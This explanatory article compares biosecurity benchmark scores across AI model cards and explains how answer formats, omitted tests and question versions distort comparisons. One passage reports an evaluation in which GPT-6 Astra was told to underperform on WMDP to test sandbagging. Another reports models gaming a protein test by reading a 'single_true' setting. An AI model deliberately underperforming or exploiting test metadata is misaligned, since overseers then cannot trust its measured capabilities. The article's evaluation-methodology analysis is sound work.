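# Comparing biosecurity test scores across AI model cards

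## Hazardous-knowledge tests and the reports that publish them

Hazardous-knowledge tests are sets of questions that measure how much an AI model knows about the biology and chemistry that could help someone cause mass harm. Companies that develop large language models run these tests around the time they release a model, and publish many of the scores in a document called a model card, system card or model report. Outsiders read the scores as a sign of how dangerous the model might be.

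A higher virology score on one model card than on another doesn't necessarily mean that the first model is more capable of helping with harm, because the same test can be run in different ways. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 with a model card that reports a score of 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, a paper from SecureBio, the pandemic-prevention organisation that built the test, reports 43.8% for the same model. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) attribute the fifteen-point difference to the answer format. OpenAI let the model pick one right answer from a list, while SecureBio required it to find all of them.

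### What a model card is for

A model card is the public report that a developer issues with a new model. Its safety section describes which dangers the developer tested for and what it found. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish model cards, and so do smaller companies, sometimes in a different format. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, has a safety chapter that starts on page 96, after a long account of how the company trained the model. Government AI safety institutes also publish safety test results. However, when Reed and colleagues picked three cards from spring 2025 to study, they found that some other companies had released no report for their flagship model, or had written too little about their chemical and biological tests to allow a useful comparison.

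Model cards are uneven partly because developers write them in a hurry. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), points to aggressive commercial schedules and to the many in-house teams and outside evaluators who contribute to a single card. Developers run the tests because of promises they made in their own safety policies, in voluntary commitments to the White House, and under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

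Developers use test scores to apply their safety policies. A policy typically describes a capability that the developer would regard as dangerous, such as giving real help to a person with modest training who wants to make a biological weapon, and says which protections the developer will add once a model reaches it. Those protections might be filters that block certain biology requests, limits on who may use the model, or a decision to keep the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) private. Test scores are a large part of the evidence developers use to decide whether a new model has reached that capability. If the model does clearly worse than human experts on a relevant test, the developer can argue that the score rules out the danger. If it does as well as they do, the developer can no longer make that argument, but showing that the model is dangerous still requires other evidence.

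Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) sets out its reasoning in full. Code World Model is a fairly small model for writing and analysing code. Under its policy, Meta aims to keep medium-impact biological or chemical weapons from people of low or moderate skill, and high-impact biological weapons from people of high skill. Meta ran a set of biology and chemistry tests on its model and on three capable models whose weights anyone could already download. Its own model scored at or below the level of the others. Meta concluded that a release would add little to the existing risk, placed the model in its "moderate" band, and published the weights.

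The decision therefore depended entirely on comparing scores between models. Meta was in a better position to do this than most readers of model cards, since it ran all four models itself and could choose the settings. It still acknowledged that it left out tasks that use images and did not test what a malicious user might gain by retraining the model. The second gap is significant for a model with public weights, because the developer cannot take them back once people have copied them.

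### Four tests that outsiders can name

**The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).** SecureBio built VCT with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. Each question describes a practical problem in a virology laboratory, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience (nearly six years on average), and 68 of them submitted over 500 questions. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed any that a non-expert could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 in text alone. The test covers virology methods that have both helpful and harmful uses, plus closely related ones. It leaves out general molecular and cell biology, and a small amount of virology that SecureBio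 judged too hazardous to include. The questions are not public, and Meta lists VCT among its private tests. Reed and colleagues note that the cards for o3 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro used an early variant of VCT, whose questions differ slightly from those in the final version.

The **Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP)** is the oldest of the four tests and the easiest to obtain. A consortium of academics and technical consultants wrote it, with the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI among the leading partners. Every question has four possible answers, so blind guessing scores 25%. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports 4,157 questions, of which 1,520 concern biology, 412 chemistry and 2,225 computer security. The version published at a machine-learning conference in July 2024 has 3,668, as does the copy in Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, part of an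 open library of tests that anyone can install and run. Model cards that deal with biological risk use the biology part and sometimes the chemistry part.

Because the questions are public, the consortium had to avoid publishing anything dangerous. It wrote questions about knowledge closely related to hazardous material, or needed before learning it, and had extra experts check each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. It withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive and used them as a private check on the public set. Two open models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the published ones, both before and after the researchers applied a method for erasing hazardous knowledge from a model. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for the sensitive ones. The result is encouraging, but it rests on only two models,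 neither of them close to today's best.

**LAB-Bench and ProtocolQA.** FutureHouse, an organisation that wants to automate scientific research, released LAB-Bench in July 2024 to measure how useful a model would be as a biologist's assistant, not how hazardous it was. *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024) describes 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories, which include searching the literature, reading figures, handling DNA sequences and working with laboratory protocols. Developers often report the protocol category, ProtocolQA, alone because following and repairing a protocol is close to what they worry about. FutureHouse released 80% of the questions and held back 20% so that it could later detect models that had seen the public ones in training. Rodriques notes that a model can beat chance by eliminating unlikely options without knowing how to work out the answer. The successor, *LABBench2*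 (2026), uses open-answer questions and more realistic contexts, and every model tested did worse on it, with accuracy 26% to 46% lower. LAB-Bench and LABBench2 scores are therefore not directly comparable.

**BioLP-bench**, published by Igor Ivanov in 2024, tests whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. The protocols cover eleven common techniques. The model answers in its own words, and a second model grades the answer. Meta counts BioLP-bench among the tests in the public domain.

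BioLP-bench and ProtocolQA can give quite different results, although they appear to measure nearly the same skill. Ivanov gives the example of GPT-4o and an older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o scored 53% on ProtocolQA and Claude scored 48%, but on BioLP-bench GPT-4o scored 17%, more than twice Claude's 7.1%. ProtocolQA's multiple-choice format raises weaker models' scores, which must narrow the gap on that test somewhat, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole discrepancy. Ivanov commented that no one knows the cause and that the tests may not measure what their builders think they measure.

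### Why a score is only a stand-in

In all four tests, a model answers questions by itself and receives a percentage score. Model cards often include two other kinds of evidence that are easy to confuse with these scores.

In a human uplift trial, researchers give some participants access to a model and leave the others with ordinary tools such as internet search, then compare how well each group does a task. Many of these trials assign participants to the groups at random. In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model freely, in the role of someone who wants to misuse it, and judge how much help they got. Unlike a fixed list of questions, this lets them follow up a worrying answer. But their findings are mostly descriptions, and teams working on different models have no common scale. Of the three methods, only hazardous-knowledge tests let developers score their models on identical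 questions. The tests also cost little to rerun on each new model, unlike trials with human participants.

Uplift trials show that strong results on computer-based tests may not carry over to laboratory work. Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, ran a study with SecureBio and university researchers in which novices with AI help consistently beat novices who had only internet search. On several benchmarks, they also beat trained experts. However, the tasks, which included VCT, were ones that people can do at a computer. A different trial put novices in a physical laboratory, and its results contrasted with what benchmarks had suggested. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that many experts had predicted a larger effect from the AI than the trial found. The trial's paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026),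 describes the step from high benchmark scores to better human performance at the bench as understudied. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both trials, so the size of the effect may have changed, but the distinction between computer and laboratory tasks still matters.

Li and colleagues argue that a low WMDP score is fairly good evidence that a model lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that a high score does not prove the model is dangerous, since it may be unable to put its knowledge together in the right order. SecureBio similarly says that VCT does not measure "hazardousness per se", because it covers standard methods that laboratories use every day for beneficial work.

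*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rates VCT as substantially more informative about real-world risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP. One reason is that VCT tests tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that researchers pick up at the bench and seldom write down. Strong models also score close to the maximum on WMDP. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports a score of around 87% for o1, a model that OpenAI released before o3, and *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* lists the biology part of WMDP among the tests that no longer separate one good model from another. Models with the same WMDP score can therefore still differ a great deal in what they can do.

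Even a reassuringly low score needs careful interpretation. A model can score badly because it lacks the knowledge, because it declined to answer, or because the testers prompted it poorly, and the percentage alone doesn't distinguish between these causes.

### Five checks before comparing two scores

The question about the two virology scores therefore breaks into five smaller ones. Their order matters because passing a later check does not make up for failing an earlier one.

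1. **Do both cards report the same test?** Many developers lean on private tests that no other company has run. If two cards have no test in common, their scores do not rank the models at all.
2. **Did both models get the same questions and the same scoring?** One test name can cover different question sets, with or without images, and different rules for what counts as correct. The two figures for o3 came apart here.
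3. **Did both developers treat refusals in the same way?** A model may decline a hazardous question, or a separate filter may block the answer. One developer may count that as a wrong answer while another drops the question or tests a version of the model that seldom refuses.
4. **Did both developers use comparable settings, and which version did they test?** Tools, time to reason, repeated attempts and the wording of the instructions can all move a score. Meta, for instance, ran its model on the text-only biology and chemistry questions without any standing instructions because the model seemed to do best that way. The version tested may also differ from the one that the public gets.
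5. **Is the gap larger than chance?** With 322 questions, a score of 40% carries an ordinary margin of error of about five points in either direction, and text-only subsets have fewer questions and a wider margin. A lead of two or three points on a test of that size could disappear with a different draw of questions.

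## Which tests each developer reports and which it leaves out

SpaceXAI and OpenAI published model cards about three weeks apart in August and September 2026, and only two biology tests appear in both. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now does business as SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has seven entries in its section on biology and chemistry tests, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has ten. The shared tests are VCT and a version of ProtocolQA in which the model writes its own answers. The other thirteen entries can't be used to rank the two models.

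### What the cards contain

Other developers' cards include some of the same tests as these two. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 system card* (2026) uses VCT in its evaluation for a capability threshold that the company calls CB-1. When Epoch AI reviewed the model cards of eight companies in June 2025, it found no information about whether Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek or xAI had run any biological tests.

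In the table below, the OpenAI and SpaceXAI rows list every test those developers report. The Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind rows list only some of each developer's tests, so a test missing from them may still be in the model card.

| Developer | Model and date of card | Biological and chemical tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, September 3, 2026 (revised September 29) | VCT; open-ended ProtocolQA; Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting; TroubleshootingBench; four tests that ask for predictions about proteins and viruses; two tests that OpenAI is retiring |
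| SpaceXAI (xAI) | Grok 4.6, August 12, 2026 (revised August 17) | VCT; Biosecurity VCT, an internal companion test; WMDP biology and chemistry; LAB-Bench; open-ended ProtocolQA; BixBench, on computational biology; refusal rate on BioUseBench, an internal set of biology requests |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Includes VCT |
| Meta | Code World Model, 2026 | Includes VCT and BioLP-bench |
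| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | Includes an early variant of VCT, and WMDP biology and chemistry |
| Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek | No card with biological tests as of June 2025 | None published as of June 2025 |

Several rows are out of date. Anthropic published another card in September 2026, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and the Google DeepMind entry is more than a year old, so neither row is a guide to what those companies report now. The last row is out of date too, since xAI also had no published biology scores in June 2025 but released its first that August.

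OpenAI reports no chemistry test, although it rates its models on a single scale for biology and chemistry together. It says biological threats could be more severe, so it focuses on them and uses the biology results as indicators for the whole category. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.6 scored 85.3% on the chemistry part of WMDP. Readers therefore can't use the two cards to compare the models on chemistry.

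OpenAI reports a WMDP score for GPT-6 Astra, but outside the biology section. To test whether the model could hide its abilities, OpenAI told it to underperform on WMDP, and its accuracy fell from the normal 84.8% to 68.9%. The 84.8% is not directly comparable with Grok 4.6's scores, because OpenAI used a sample of 400 questions and gives no breakdown by subject, while SpaceXAI reports biology, chemistry and computer security separately.

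Some cards also mention tests without publishing the results. OpenAI counts red-teaming and earlier uplift studies in physical laboratories as part of its evidence on GPT-6 Astra, but gives no figures for them in the card's biology section. Meta reported in 2025 that it had tested its Llama 4 models for chemical, biological and related risks. According to Epoch AI, Meta gave no details except that the testing included red-teaming.

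### What has changed since spring 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini had four biological tests. The GPT-6 Astra card still includes three of them: VCT, open-ended ProtocolQA, and Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting, a private set of 60 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. TroubleshootingBench appears to have replaced the fourth. It has 156 questions, written by scientists, about 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves.

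These tests all concern what OpenAI calls High capability, meaning that a model could give a novice meaningful help with creating a known threat. OpenAI has made bigger changes to its tests for Critical capability, the level above, at which a model could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat or do the whole job without human help. It is retiring two of its three earlier tests for this level and adding three new ones that use unpublished laboratory data from outside scientists.

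OpenAI gives a reason for retiring each of the two tests. One asked the model to choose which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI did not tell the model how many candidates were correct, but some interim versions inferred the number from a software setting whose name included "single_true". The other test asked the model to design DNA sequences, which OpenAI scored using another AI system's predictions. A better score might only mean that the model had learned to copy that system's mistakes. Both reasons are specific enough for other researchers to judge, and either would justify dropping the test whatever the model had scored.

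The tests OpenAI reports can also differ between models from the same period. The June 2026 card for *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* includes a test called Biorisk Knowledge, but the GPT-6 Astra card from three months later does not.

Anthropic had the widest range of testing in spring 2025. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes ten kinds of evaluation, including virology questions with images, LAB-Bench, private questions about bioweapons, red-teaming by experts, and a human uplift trial. In the trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and some with a version of Claude without safeguards. *Human uplift trials* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compares seven developers and lists a trial for Anthropic but none for OpenAI, Google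 DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu.

Developers have reported VCT more consistently through these changes than any other test, and it appears in every row of the table that lists any tests. This is probably because developers have arranged to share it. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks scores on dangerous capabilities, quotes Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes VCT as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", an industry body.

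### xAI's list from Grok 4 to Grok 4.6

xAI has changed its tests several times in a little over a year, which makes it a useful case to follow. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that such a report was standard in the industry and that Musk had long warned about the dangers of AI.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date August 20, almost five weeks after Nolan's article. In it, xAI calls the model's expert-level biology capabilities its area of highest concern, and reports a score of 60% on the text-only part of VCT, against 22.1% for human experts. Anyone comparing model cards in July would have had no figure for Grok 4 at all, although the public was already using the model.

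The table shows the scores from four of the cards that followed. The Grok 4 figures are for the API version.

| Test | Grok 4 (August 2025) | Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | Grok 4.6 (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 87% | 87% | 91% | 90.0% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 83% | 84% | 90% | 85.3% |
| VCT | 60% | 61% | 54% | 67.4% |
| BioLP-bench | 47% | 37% | Not reported | Not reported |
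| ProtocolQA, multiple-choice | Not reported | 79% | 79% | No separate score |
| CloningScenarios (part of LAB-Bench) | Not reported | 46% | 67% | No separate score |
| FigQA (part of LAB-Bench) | Not reported | 34% | 66% | Not reported |
| LAB-Bench, one combined score | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 80.7% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 79.6% |
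| BixBench | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 93.8% |
| Human scores for comparison | VCT and BioLP-bench | All seven tests | All six tests | None |

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is the fullest of the four on how people perform. It adds three parts of LAB-Bench and prints a human score beside every biology and chemistry result. Five months later BioLP-bench had gone. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives no reason for this.

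The Grok 4.20 card also gives Grok 4's VCT score as 55%, while the two earlier cards give 60%. In those cards, xAI notes that it used only the text questions. The Grok 4.20 card omits this note, so xAI may have switched to a different set of questions. xAI also writes that Grok 4.20 does worse than people on CloningScenarios, but the card's table shows the model scoring 67% and people 60%. The sentence was true of Grok 4.1 and appears in nearly the same words in that model's card, so xAI probably copied it.

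By August 2026, SpaceXAI had also dropped the human scores from its model card. SpaceXAI concludes that Grok 4.6 falls below the safety thresholds in the company's own risk framework, but it doesn't print those thresholds next to the scores. A reader who sees only this card can't tell that Grok 4.6's 67.4% on VCT is about three times the human expert score in xAI's earlier cards.

### How much of the testing is comparable

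Epoch AI counted how much of each developer's biological testing in spring 2025 consisted of benchmarks, meaning closed-ended questions that a computer can grade. The share was around 40% for Anthropic, 50% for OpenAI and 80% for Google DeepMind.

These percentages are based on very small numbers. Four of Anthropic's ten evaluations were benchmarks, compared with two of OpenAI's four and four of Google DeepMind's five. Anthropic's share is lower than Google DeepMind's only because it ran more evaluations of other kinds.

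The percentages also depend on how Epoch counted. Anthropic used four parts of LAB-Bench, which Epoch counted as one evaluation. Counting them separately would give Anthropic seven benchmarks out of thirteen, or 54%. Epoch also left out one computer-graded OpenAI test with open-ended answers, and including it would raise OpenAI's share from 50% to 75%. The ranking of the three companies could therefore change under a different counting method.

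Epoch argued that benchmarks are valuable because they are the only evaluations that outsiders can easily compare across developers. Anthropic's uplift trial is harder to compare. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, and Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the unaided result. That would be 125%, but Epoch could not tell from the card whether the scale goes above 100%. Another developer would need to know how the graders awarded points to compare its own trial with this one.

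The 2026 cards support Epoch's claim only in part. On VCT, Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% and GPT-6 Astra 55.78%, a gap of about 12 points. On open-ended ProtocolQA, Grok 4.6 scored 79.6% and GPT-6 Astra 41.36%, a gap of about 38 points. The companies probably ran different versions of ProtocolQA, since two leading models seem unlikely to differ so much at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions to ask for a short answer, and found that a scientist at the 80th percentile scored 54%. SpaceXAI asks the model to name the single most important mistake in a protocol, and doesn't give the number of questions or a human score. Epoch similarly warns in its notes that VCT can be given in several formats, some harder for models than others, and that OpenAI had its own version of ProtocolQA.

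Evaluations that don't use a fixed list of questions can be comparable too, if one organisation runs them. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, SecureBio tested it on ReproBAIT, in which a model must rebuild biological AI systems from published papers. Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 69% on the same six tasks. OpenAI's new prediction tests also produce exact numbers, but they use unpublished data, so another developer could not run them without help from OpenAI or its partners. Comparability seems to depend on giving different models the same material under the same rules. Benchmarks make this easy, which is a good reason for developers to use more of the same ones.

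OpenAI has moved the other way. By Epoch's definition, only two of the eight tests it is keeping are benchmarks (VCT, and Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting), or 25%, down from 50% for o3. The new tests may well be better measures of dangerous capability, since they ask models to predict real experimental results, but for now nobody outside OpenAI can use them to compare its models with a competitor's.

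### How omission distorts a comparison

Every score in a card can be accurate and the comparison can still go wrong, because readers see only the tests that the developer chose to publish. Grok 4 is a good example. Its own card had four biology and chemistry tests, and Grok 4 beat human experts on all of them. The Grok 4.1 card then added Grok 4's results on three parts of LAB-Bench, and people did better on all three:

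- 79% against 76% on ProtocolQA
- 77% against 29% on FigQA, which tests reading scientific figures
- 60% against 45% on CloningScenarios, which tests planning genetic experiments

Grok 4 was first reported to beat experts on four tests out of four, and later on four out of seven, although the model had not changed. Leaving out the other three tests had made it look more capable than it was.

Leaving out a test can also make a model look safer. OpenAI gives each of its tests an "indicative threshold", usually a strong expert's score, and treats a result above it as a sign of High capability. GPT-6 Astra passed three of the four thresholds for that level:

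- 55.78% on VCT, with a threshold of 31%
- 90% on Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting, with a threshold of 80%, if refusals count as correct answers
- 48.44% on TroubleshootingBench, with a threshold of 36.4%

The model missed only the ProtocolQA threshold, scoring 41.36% against 54%. OpenAI is considering retiring both troubleshooting tests because it believes models may have reached the highest scores they can get on them. If it retired the tests without replacing them, the same model would pass one threshold out of two. A reader comparing the resulting model card with an older one might conclude that the danger had fallen.

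Developers that run more tests can also look worse, because each test can set off a false alarm. If each test had a one in ten chance of a false alarm and the tests were independent, a developer that ran four tests would have about a 34% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.9⁴), and a developer that ran ten would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real tests overlap, which would lower both figures, but the developer with ten tests would still have more chances to report something worrying. Epoch AI counted ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and four for o3, so this affects any comparison of those two cards by their number of warning signs.

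A missing card is the worst case, because readers can easily take the lack of scores as good news. In July 2025, a list of published VCT scores would have put o3 near the top and left out Grok 4. The card xAI published in August gave Grok 4 a score of 60% on the text questions.

### Why developers leave tests out

Developers have several legitimate reasons to drop a test. The most common is saturation, when a test no longer separates strong models. WMDP is saturated, and every Grok model in the table scores between 87% and 91% on its biology part.

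Developers don't always mean the same thing by "saturated." Anthropic described VCT as saturated in its card for Claude Opus 4 because the model had done better than human experts. Epoch AI thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score on the test at the time was 43.8%. Grok 4.6 has since reached 67.4%, so scores still had plenty of room to rise in 2025.

OpenAI says TroubleshootingBench may be close to saturation, although GPT-6 Astra scored only 48.44%, or 63.46% with refusals counted as correct. Errors or ambiguities in the questions could keep scores from rising much higher, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI keeps the questions private.

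Epoch acknowledges that some details are too hazardous to publish, but doubts that this explains all the omissions, because cards often leave out harmless facts such as the range of possible scores on a test or who did the red-teaming. Hazard also doesn't explain why xAI stopped reporting BioLP-bench, a public test on which it had already published two scores.

Cost is a good explanation for why uplift trials are scarce, particularly those in physical laboratories. Epoch suggests running such trials at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of for every model. Cost doesn't explain well why a developer would drop a question-based test it has already set up. Lack of time could explain a late card, and may explain Grok 4's, but xAI doesn't discuss the delay in the card.

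Epoch points out that companies also have an incentive to test too little or under-report, because finding a dangerous capability brings extra safety measures that slow a release. SpaceXAI has said publicly that it considers refusing legitimate biological work as serious a risk as helping with misuse. A company with this view might be reluctant to publish results that would lead to stricter limits, but the statement is about refusals and doesn't show how SpaceXAI chooses its tests.

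GPT-6 Astra's results on the two tests OpenAI retired were reassuring. It scored 0% on the protein test, where the threshold was 30%, and 11.27% on the DNA test, where the threshold was 90%. It therefore seems unlikely that OpenAI retired the tests to hide alarming results. xAI's last published score on BioLP-bench, which it also dropped, was mildly reassuring at 37%, slightly below the human score of 38%. But nobody outside xAI knows what Grok 4.20 would have scored.

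The Grok 4.6 card no longer includes human scores, which looks worse because comparison with those scores made the VCT result stand out. But SpaceXAI had also redesigned the whole card by then, and the scores may have been lost in the process. Epoch noticed something similar at OpenAI, where the biology section for o3 and o4-mini was much shorter than those for the earlier o1 and o3-mini. Haste would explain the shorter section just as well as concealment would.

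xAI has also corrected itself in public. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI disclosed that earlier cards had reported refusal rates for English prompts only, when they were supposed to cover several languages. A company that was determined to look good could have kept quiet about this.

This evidence is too thin to show whether any developer dropped a test to hide a result. Model cards can't settle the question because they leave out tests that a developer ran and decided not to publish. A developer could remove much of the doubt by announcing which tests it will run and then accounting for each one in the card. OpenAI has done part of this for its two retired tests by publishing their scores one last time and explaining why it dropped them.

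## Whether two scores come from the same questions and scoring

When the same test appears in two model cards, the next step is to find out whether both developers used the same questions and marked the answers in the same way. The easy comparison that Epoch AI values in benchmarks depends on these details. There are five to look for, usually in the paragraph that introduces the test, a footnote or a chart caption.

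1. **The number of questions.** Different totals mean different sets of questions. Equal totals are a good sign, though a developer can replace questions without changing the total.
2. **The subset.** A developer may have used the whole test or only part of it, such as one subject or the questions without images.
3. **The answer format.** The model may pick one option, pick every correct option, or answer in its own words.
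4. **The scoring rule.** This covers whether a partly correct answer earns anything, and which questions count towards the total.
5. **The grader.** Software can check a chosen letter. If the model writes its own answer, a person or another model has to judge it.

If any of the five differs, or if either developer leaves one out, the reader should treat the scores as results from two different tests. A missing detail can hide a difference of fifteen points or more. Each score is still useful within its own card, where the developer has often tested its older models the same way.

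### o1 and o3 on the virology test

According to its card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) gave its models 350 virology questions from SecureBio in the single-select format. o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. A reader in April 2025 could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had made no progress on virology between the two models.

SecureBio later tested both models with its multiple-response format. Reed and colleagues set the two pairs of results side by side:

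| | OpenAI's card | SecureBio's test |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 350 | 322 |
| Answer format | Single-select | Multiple-response |
| o1 | 59% | 35% |
| o3 | 59% | 44% |

The tie became a nine-point lead for o3. SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI was not ignoring an established method.

A reader who follows the procedure stops at the first row, because OpenAI used an early set of questions that differs from the final one. But some arithmetic shows roughly how much that difference matters. o3 answered about 206 of the 350 questions correctly. Suppose that SecureBio's 322 questions were all among those 350, so that 28 dropped out. o3's score on the remaining 322 would be 55% (178 correct) if it had answered all 28 correctly, and 64% (206 correct) if it had answered them all wrongly. Both figures are well above 44%. SecureBio may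 also have rewritten some questions, but Reed and colleagues describe the two sets as only slightly different. The answer format therefore probably explains most of the fall, although OpenAI and SecureBio may also have run the models with different settings.

Switching from single-select to multiple-response questions lowered o1's score by 24 points, from 59% to 35%, but lowered o3's by only 15. A single-select score therefore can't be converted into a multiple-response score by subtracting a fixed number of points. Subtracting o3's 15 points from o1's 59% would give 44%, which is nine points too high.

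The same problem affected other cards from that spring. Google DeepMind also used the single-select format for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Anthropic used multiple-response for Claude Opus 4, so readers could not have used the three cards to rank the companies' models on virology. SecureBio could rank o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because it ran both itself. Gemini scored 37.6%, about six points below o3. Human scores also differed by format, with virologists averaging 40% in OpenAI's version and 22.1% in SecureBio's.

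### Why the answer format changes the score

Part of the difference is due to chance. With five options and one correct answer, a model that guesses blindly is right 20% of the time. In the multiple-response format, each of the five statements may be true or false, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. If at least one statement is true, 31 remain, and a blind guess among them is right about 3% of the time.

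The number of statements per question also affects scores. In the version of VCT that Reflection AI used to test its Beam model, each question has four to ten statements. The table shows the score from blind guessing for different numbers of statements. The last column shows the score for an imaginary model that judges each statement correctly 85% of the time.

| Statements per question | Guessing, single-select | Guessing, multiple-response | 85% of statements right, multiple-response |
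|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 6.7% | 52% |
| 5 | 20% | 3.2% | 44% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 20% |

Guessing could explain part of the o1 and o3 result. If every question had five options and a model either knew the answer or guessed blindly, o3's 44% in the multiple-response format would mean that it knew about 42% of the answers. In the single-select format it would also guess a fifth of the remaining 58% correctly, for a total of about 54%. The same calculation takes o1 from 35% to about 46%. Under these assumptions, guessing accounts for roughly 10 of o3's 15 extra points and 11 of o1's 24.

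Partial knowledge probably explains much of the rest. A model that can rule out three of five options but must guess between the other two has a 50% chance of answering correctly in the single-select format. In the multiple-response format, the answer could be one remaining statement, the other, or both, so its chance is one in three.

Partial knowledge also helps explain why the harder format separated the two models. If a model judges each of five statements correctly 85% of the time, it gets all five right 44% of the time (0.85⁵). At 81% per statement, it gets all five right 35% of the time. A four-point gap on single statements becomes a nine-point gap on whole questions, and 44% and 35% are the scores of o3 and o1. This is only an illustration, because it treats the five judgments as independent, and a model that misunderstands a question will tend to get several of its statements wrong.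 Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling and could no longer show improvement. That is plausible, but two models with slightly different abilities could also have both scored 59% by chance.

The scoring rule is a separate choice from the format. Reflection AI writes its rule as a formula:

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

Here N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of correct statements for question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set the model selected. The bracket equals 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise. If a question has five statements, two of them correct, and the model selects only one of those two, it has judged four of the five statements correctly but scores 0. A developer that gave credit for each statement would score the same answer 0.8. Developers using either method could truthfully describe their test as multiple-response.

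Software that reads the answers can also lower a score. Reflection AI ran its tests with Inspect AI, a widely used evaluation tool whose instructions show where the answer letters go with a placeholder that starts with a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign into their answers, and the software then recorded no answer even though the choice was clear. Reflection AI removed the sign from every model's answers before scoring them. If a developer missed the problem, a model that was right half the time would lose three percentage points if 6% of its answers had the extra sign.

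### Versions and subsets of VCT

VCT scores can come from at least three sets of questions: the early set of 350, the first published version of 322, and VCT-V2, which has 279 and dates from July 24, 2026. VCT-V2 has 172 questions with images and 107 without, while the first published version had 221 and 101. SecureBio must therefore have added at least six text questions, either new or reworked from questions with images. It had earlier found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key, and it may have corrected or dropped some of them.

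Two matching scores from 2026 show how easily a test's version and question subset can mislead readers. SecureBio reported 52.0% for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the highest score it had seen at that point. Reflection AI reports 52% for Beam, whose weights are public. These scores alone don't show that anyone can now download a model as good at virology troubleshooting as GPT-5.5 was.

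| Model | Tested by | Score | Questions | Images | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | 59% | 350 | Yes | Single-select |
| o3 | SecureBio | 43.8% | 322 | 221 questions | Multiple-response |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | SecureBio | 52.0% | 322 | 221 questions | Multiple-response |
| Beam | Reflection AI | 52% | 107, from VCT-V2 | None | Multiple-response |
| Grok 4.6 | SpaceXAI | 67.4% | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |

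Beam answered only the 107 text questions in VCT-V2. The other 172 are image questions and make up more than 60% of the test, so Beam's score on the complete test could in principle be anywhere from 20%, if it got them all wrong, to 82%, if it got them all right. Reflection AI warns that its result applies only to the text questions. SecureBio charts GPT-5.5's score on the text questions separately, and that would be a fairer number to compare with Beam's, though it comes from the older version of the test.

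Only two rows, SecureBio's scores for o3 and GPT-5.5, pass every check, and they show a rise of about eight points. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a third score that may belong with them, about 54% for the model that followed GPT-5.5. But this short public summary doesn't include the number of questions, so a careful reader would check the full report before adding this score to the series.

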